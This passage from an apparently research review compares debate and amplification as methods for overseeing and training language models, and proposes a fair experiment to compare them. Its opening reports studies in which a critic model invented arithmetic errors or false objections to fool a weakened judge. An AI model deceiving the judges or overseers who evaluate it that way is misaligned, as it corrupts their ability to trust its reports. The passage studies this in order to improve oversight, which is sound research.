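A judge can also get worse while the model it trains gets better. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge and told the critic to mislead it, the critic invented arithmetic errors and the judge believed them. The solver's accuracy still improved about as much as with an ordinary critic. Another team's solver improved on easier mathematics problems while its critic learned to fool the judge with false objections. The solvers may have improved because a correct solution is still their best chance of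 winning, even when the judge is unreliable.

That would be of little help to someone who also wants to use the critic. In a further test, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to reward a critic. It learned to recognise wrong solutions but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth. In models trained by imitation, Saunders and colleagues had found a similar gap between recognising a flaw and explaining it.

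Mathematics may also be a poor test of debate. The judge rules on the final answer, and a faulty argument can still reach the right one. Elasky and colleagues saw this even on recent olympiad problems, where models reached correct answers through intermediate steps that made no sense. A critic who exposes such a step hasn't shown that the answer is wrong, so the judge may still have to solve the problem.

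### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have trained the same model on the same task by both pure supervised amplification and debate. The benchmark by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues does not include amplification, and the debate training experiments compare debate with other rewards, not with training a model to copy a human-and-model team.

The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues comes closest to comparing the two methods, because people judged the same sentences with different kinds of help. Those who saw evidence did significantly better than those who saw two opposing arguments. But the evidence came from a fixed search, and people could not ask the model anything. The opposing arguments were prepared statements with no replies, from a model that had never been trained to win debates. The result is therefore better evidence about how to present information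 to raters than about either training method.

Comparing figures across studies is no substitute for a direct comparison. Bowman's participants gained 18 points on MMLU over working alone, and Elasky's best judge gained about 16 over hearing only the proposer, but the first figure is accuracy and the second is macro-F1. The models are four years apart, Bowman's overseers were human while Elasky's was a model, and the tasks have little in common. The baselines also differ, because Bowman's participants started with no help and Elasky's judge already had a proposed solution.

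The studies test different assumptions. Bowman's result supports the first step of amplification, that a person who questions a model can outperform it. It doesn't show whether training the model to copy the team's answers improves it, or whether a second or third round would help further. Researchers have now used debate to train models, but with models as judges and on problems that have known answers. Debate therefore has more evidence than amplification as a training method for language models, mainly because researchers have tried training with it.

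A fair test could start from one model and give each method the same questions and the same number of hours from the same people. In one version, the people would question the model and the model would learn to copy their answers over several rounds, while in the other they would judge its debates. Researchers would then compare the two trained models' unaided answers with an expert answer key not used in training. They could also train a third model to copy its own best answers, without human sub-questions, to measure how much of any gain came from the extra computation alone.
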